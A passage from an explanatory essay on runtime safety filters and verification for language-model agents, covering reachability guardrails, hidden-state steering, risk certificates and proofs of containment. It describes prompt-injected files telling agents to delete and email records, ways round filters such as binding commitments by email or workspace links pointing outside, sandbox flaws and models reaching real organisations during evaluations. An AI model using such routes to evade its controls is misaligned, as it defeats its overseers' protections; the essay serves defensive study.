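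The second test resembles the spending limit. A shopping cart holds up to ten items, and the agent can remove at most five before checkout, when the total must be under $50. Refusing to act doesn't help because checkout happens anyway. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the small model it was based on succeeded with five.

This problem also has an exact answer. If k removals remain, the best plan is to remove the k most expensive items, so

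V = 50 − (cart total − price of the k most expensive items)

Suppose the prices are 25, 20, 15, 12, 12, 11, 10, 10, 9 and 8 dollars. The total is $132, and removing the five most expensive items leaves $48, so V = 2. If the agent first removes the $8 item, the lowest total it can still reach is $52, so V = −2. The cart is now certain to exceed the budget, even though the agent has only removed an item. A few lines of code could compute this V, whereas the guardrail took 150 hours to train and missed one cart in eight. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guardrail, because it reads the page as text and its training method can also be used where nobody knows a formula.

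In the third test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 55% to 25% of runs. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 68% to 57%. Pandya and colleagues had given the guardrail the correct steering choice, so this test measured only whether it could present that choice persuasively. Advice is a weak fallback because the driver can ignore it, and the theorem's fifth condition requires a fallback with more authority.

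### Borrowed methods and borrowed guarantees

Pandya and colleagues borrowed the method of reachability filters and state that they offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their results can still be useful, but the support for them comes from simulated runs.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) claims a narrow guarantee. Its method works on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while writing. A classifier learns which hidden states go with harmful text, and the method pushes the state back whenever it crosses the learned boundary. In the paper's tests, this substantially reduced the success of attacks designed to elicit such text.

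The mathematics comes from control barrier functions, which are related to the value function V. Tran and colleagues assume that the method can move the hidden state in any direction, so keeping it on the safe side of the boundary is fairly easy. It is harder to make the boundary separate harmful text from harmless text, and their guarantee holds only if it does. The training labels are coarse because every word of an unsafe response is labeled unsafe, including a harmless opening such as "Here is".

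A guarantee about whole tasks comes from Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. Engineers describe the situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has received confirmation. Logs of earlier tasks show how often each action led from one combination of facts to another. Since the true probabilities may differ from these frequencies, the method keeps a set C of all the probabilities that the logs cannot rule out. It then computes an upper limit R on the risk of harm within k steps:

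R_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s') R_{k−1}(s')

R is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has halted. The first maximum accounts for the worst controller, and the second accounts for the worst probabilities. The method forbids actions one by one until R at the start of the task is below a chosen limit. The limit then holds, with a chosen confidence over the logs, for every model that takes only the actions the filter allows.

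Baheri and Wei built such a filter from 4,000 tasks performed by a scripted agent in a simulated file system. They then tested it on the scripted agent and six versions of small language models, with 150 tasks each. In about a quarter of the tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete records and email them out. Without the filter, the worst of these seven controllers caused harm in 85% of tasks. With the filter, none caused harm in a total of 1,050 tasks, which is compatible with an average harm rate of up to 0.29%.

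The filter did not always reduce usefulness. One model's success rate rose from 3% to 39% because, after the filter blocked a command, the model went back and asked for the confirmation it had skipped. Another model tried the same forbidden command every time and never completed a task.

The statistics alone can rule out only fairly common harms. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the agent has taken it 4,000 times without the harmful one occurring. With 100 combinations of state and action and 95% confidence, the formula still allows the harmful outcome a probability of 3.2%. Reducing that to 0.1% would take about four million recorded uses of the action. In the simulated file system, the certified risk was zero to two decimal places, probably because the filter forbade the commands that could lead to harm. Engineers had listed the possible outcomes of each command, and the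 guarantee does not hold if they left one out.

It also requires the chosen facts to include everything from the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this on their logs, and the test correctly detected the omission when they deleted the fact about confirmation. They point out that such a test can refute a choice of facts but never prove it right. If the history can shift an outcome's probability by one percentage point beyond what the facts capture, the limit on the risk rises by up to ten percentage points over a ten-step task.

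Adaptive opponents are harder to account for because the method assumes that the environment responds the same way whichever model is acting. A file system meets this assumption, but a seller who recognises a particular model may change tactics.

### Proofs about a narrow interface

Enforcing the spending limit did not require predicting what the model or the seller would do, because every payment went through the ledger. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) generalises this idea to the software that carries out an agent's actions. It treats the language model as a source of arbitrary actions and proves that the software enforces a policy for every possible sequence of them.

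The theorem compares two state machines. An abstract one describes what the policy allows, and a concrete one describes how the software operates. The proof needs two facts:

1. The abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
2. For every step of the concrete machine, the abstract machine has a matching step with the same action, and if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete one.

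By induction, every step of the concrete machine then obeys the policy. A corollary extends this result to the real world, provided every external effect of the running software corresponds to an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this condition "effect exclusivity".

The theorem has been applied to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each part in under three seconds. The proof is easier than one for a learned V because the rules are exact and there is no network to approximate.

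Language models wrote the formal specifications. The specification for one of the two test programs left out a record of what the program did, so a rule about that record was automatically true and forbade nothing. The proof still succeeded, and the specification passed three separate checks meant to catch bad specifications. The constant V = −7 has the opposite flaw, because it labels every state unsafe.

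Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem concerns the concrete state machine, and that no proof connects this machine to the running Python program in matters such as timing, simultaneous processes or hardware. The theorem covers only properties expressible in terms of actions, their arguments, recorded events and the system's state, so it does not cover whether a message deceives someone.

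The guarantee is also stronger when each permitted action can do less. If one permitted action is "run any command", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions doesn't limit which commands it runs. A rule that keeps the agent to files in its workspace can also fail, because a file inside the workspace can be a link to one outside it. To enforce the rule, the software must follow any links before it checks the path.

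The purchasing agent can bypass its ledger in a similar way. If it can email sellers, it might write "send me twenty chairs and an invoice". The company may then owe the money even though no order went through the filter. To restore the guarantee, an engineer would have to stop the agent from making commitments by email, which requires judging what the emails mean.

Engineers can also be wrong about which effects are possible. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that were wrongly assumed to be isolated.

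### When the guarantee can transfer

These cases suggest four conditions for carrying a filter's guarantee over to a language-model agent:

1. Engineers know every channel through which the agent can act, and the filter covers them all.
2. They have a model of what each action does, and they can check it.
3. They can define failure by variables that the filter observes.
4. A safe fallback is available at every moment.

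The table applies them to a model that runs part of a chemical plant, a coding agent in an isolated environment, and a general assistant.

| Condition | Plant controller | Isolated coding agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of channels | Valves, pumps and heaters | Files and network, if the isolation holds | None, because people can act on any answer |
| Checkable model of effects | Physics and plant measurements | Good for files, poor for the code's later use | Only for narrow tasks |
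| Observable failure | Level, temperature and pressure | Forbidden connections or file changes | Rarely |
| Safe fallback | A tested shutdown procedure | Stop and restore a saved copy | No single response |

The plant controller poses an almost ordinary filter problem. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes safety filters that correct a language model's commands before they reach the machinery. Suppose a tank's level can rise by 2 cm per second with the inlet valve open, and the valve takes 30 seconds to close at a steady rate. The level can rise by up to 30 cm after the valve starts to close, so the filter has to start closing it before the level is within 30 cm of the rim. The filter runs separately from the language model, so it can act in time even though the model may take 20 seconds to answer.

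For the coding agent, the guarantee can cover what happens inside the environment. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, which confines the whole program, because their proof doesn't cover the layers below the agent's software. Sandboxes have faults too, and Moon and Varshney cite a Linux flaw that gave attackers extra privileges and went undetected for nearly a decade.

The guarantee also ends when someone takes the code out of the sandbox. A program that deletes customer records on a certain date can pass through the sandbox without breaking its rules. Reviewing and testing the code before release may catch the deletion, but that is a separate safeguard and can also miss it.

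The general assistant as a whole meets none of the conditions, but engineers can still protect some of its tools. For example, they can verify its spending limit even if they can't verify its advice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, describes developers combining spending caps with restricted credentials, sandboxes and human approval for irreversible actions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a system called Progent that uses a fixed procedure to check the name and arguments of every tool call.

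### When doing nothing causes harm

Refusal is the only fallback for many language-model guardrails. Pandya and colleagues included a filter of this type in their driving tests. It had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

For some systems, critics can rightly object that a guarantee based on refusal protects the operator and leaves the user with the harm caused by inaction. Where engineers can observe that harm, they can add it to the failure set, so the objection doesn't rule out a guarantee.

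Suppose the purchasing agent also orders someone's medicine. It has $210 left until its limit resets in 12 days. A refill costs $180 and takes two days to arrive, and the person has ten days' supply. If the agent asks to buy headphones for $60, the filter should refuse. The remaining $150 would not pay for the refill, and an order placed after the reset would arrive four days too late. Neither the budget nor the medicine has run out, but after the purchase the agent would have to either exceed its limit or let the medicine run out. The filter also has to order the refill in time, so it can no longer use doing nothing as its fallback.

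If the price of the refill rises to $220, no action satisfies both rules, and a person has to decide which one to break. Baheri and Wei's filter can always halt and hand control to a human. They assume this is safe, but it might not be if nobody is awake to respond. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that human approval also adds cost and slows the system.

A general assistant has no equivalent of the medicine count. "Call an ambulance" would be a good fallback for someone with chest pain but would not help someone facing eviction tomorrow. The assistant has to understand the person's situation to choose between fallbacks, and a filter built on that understanding depends on the same judgement it was supposed to check.
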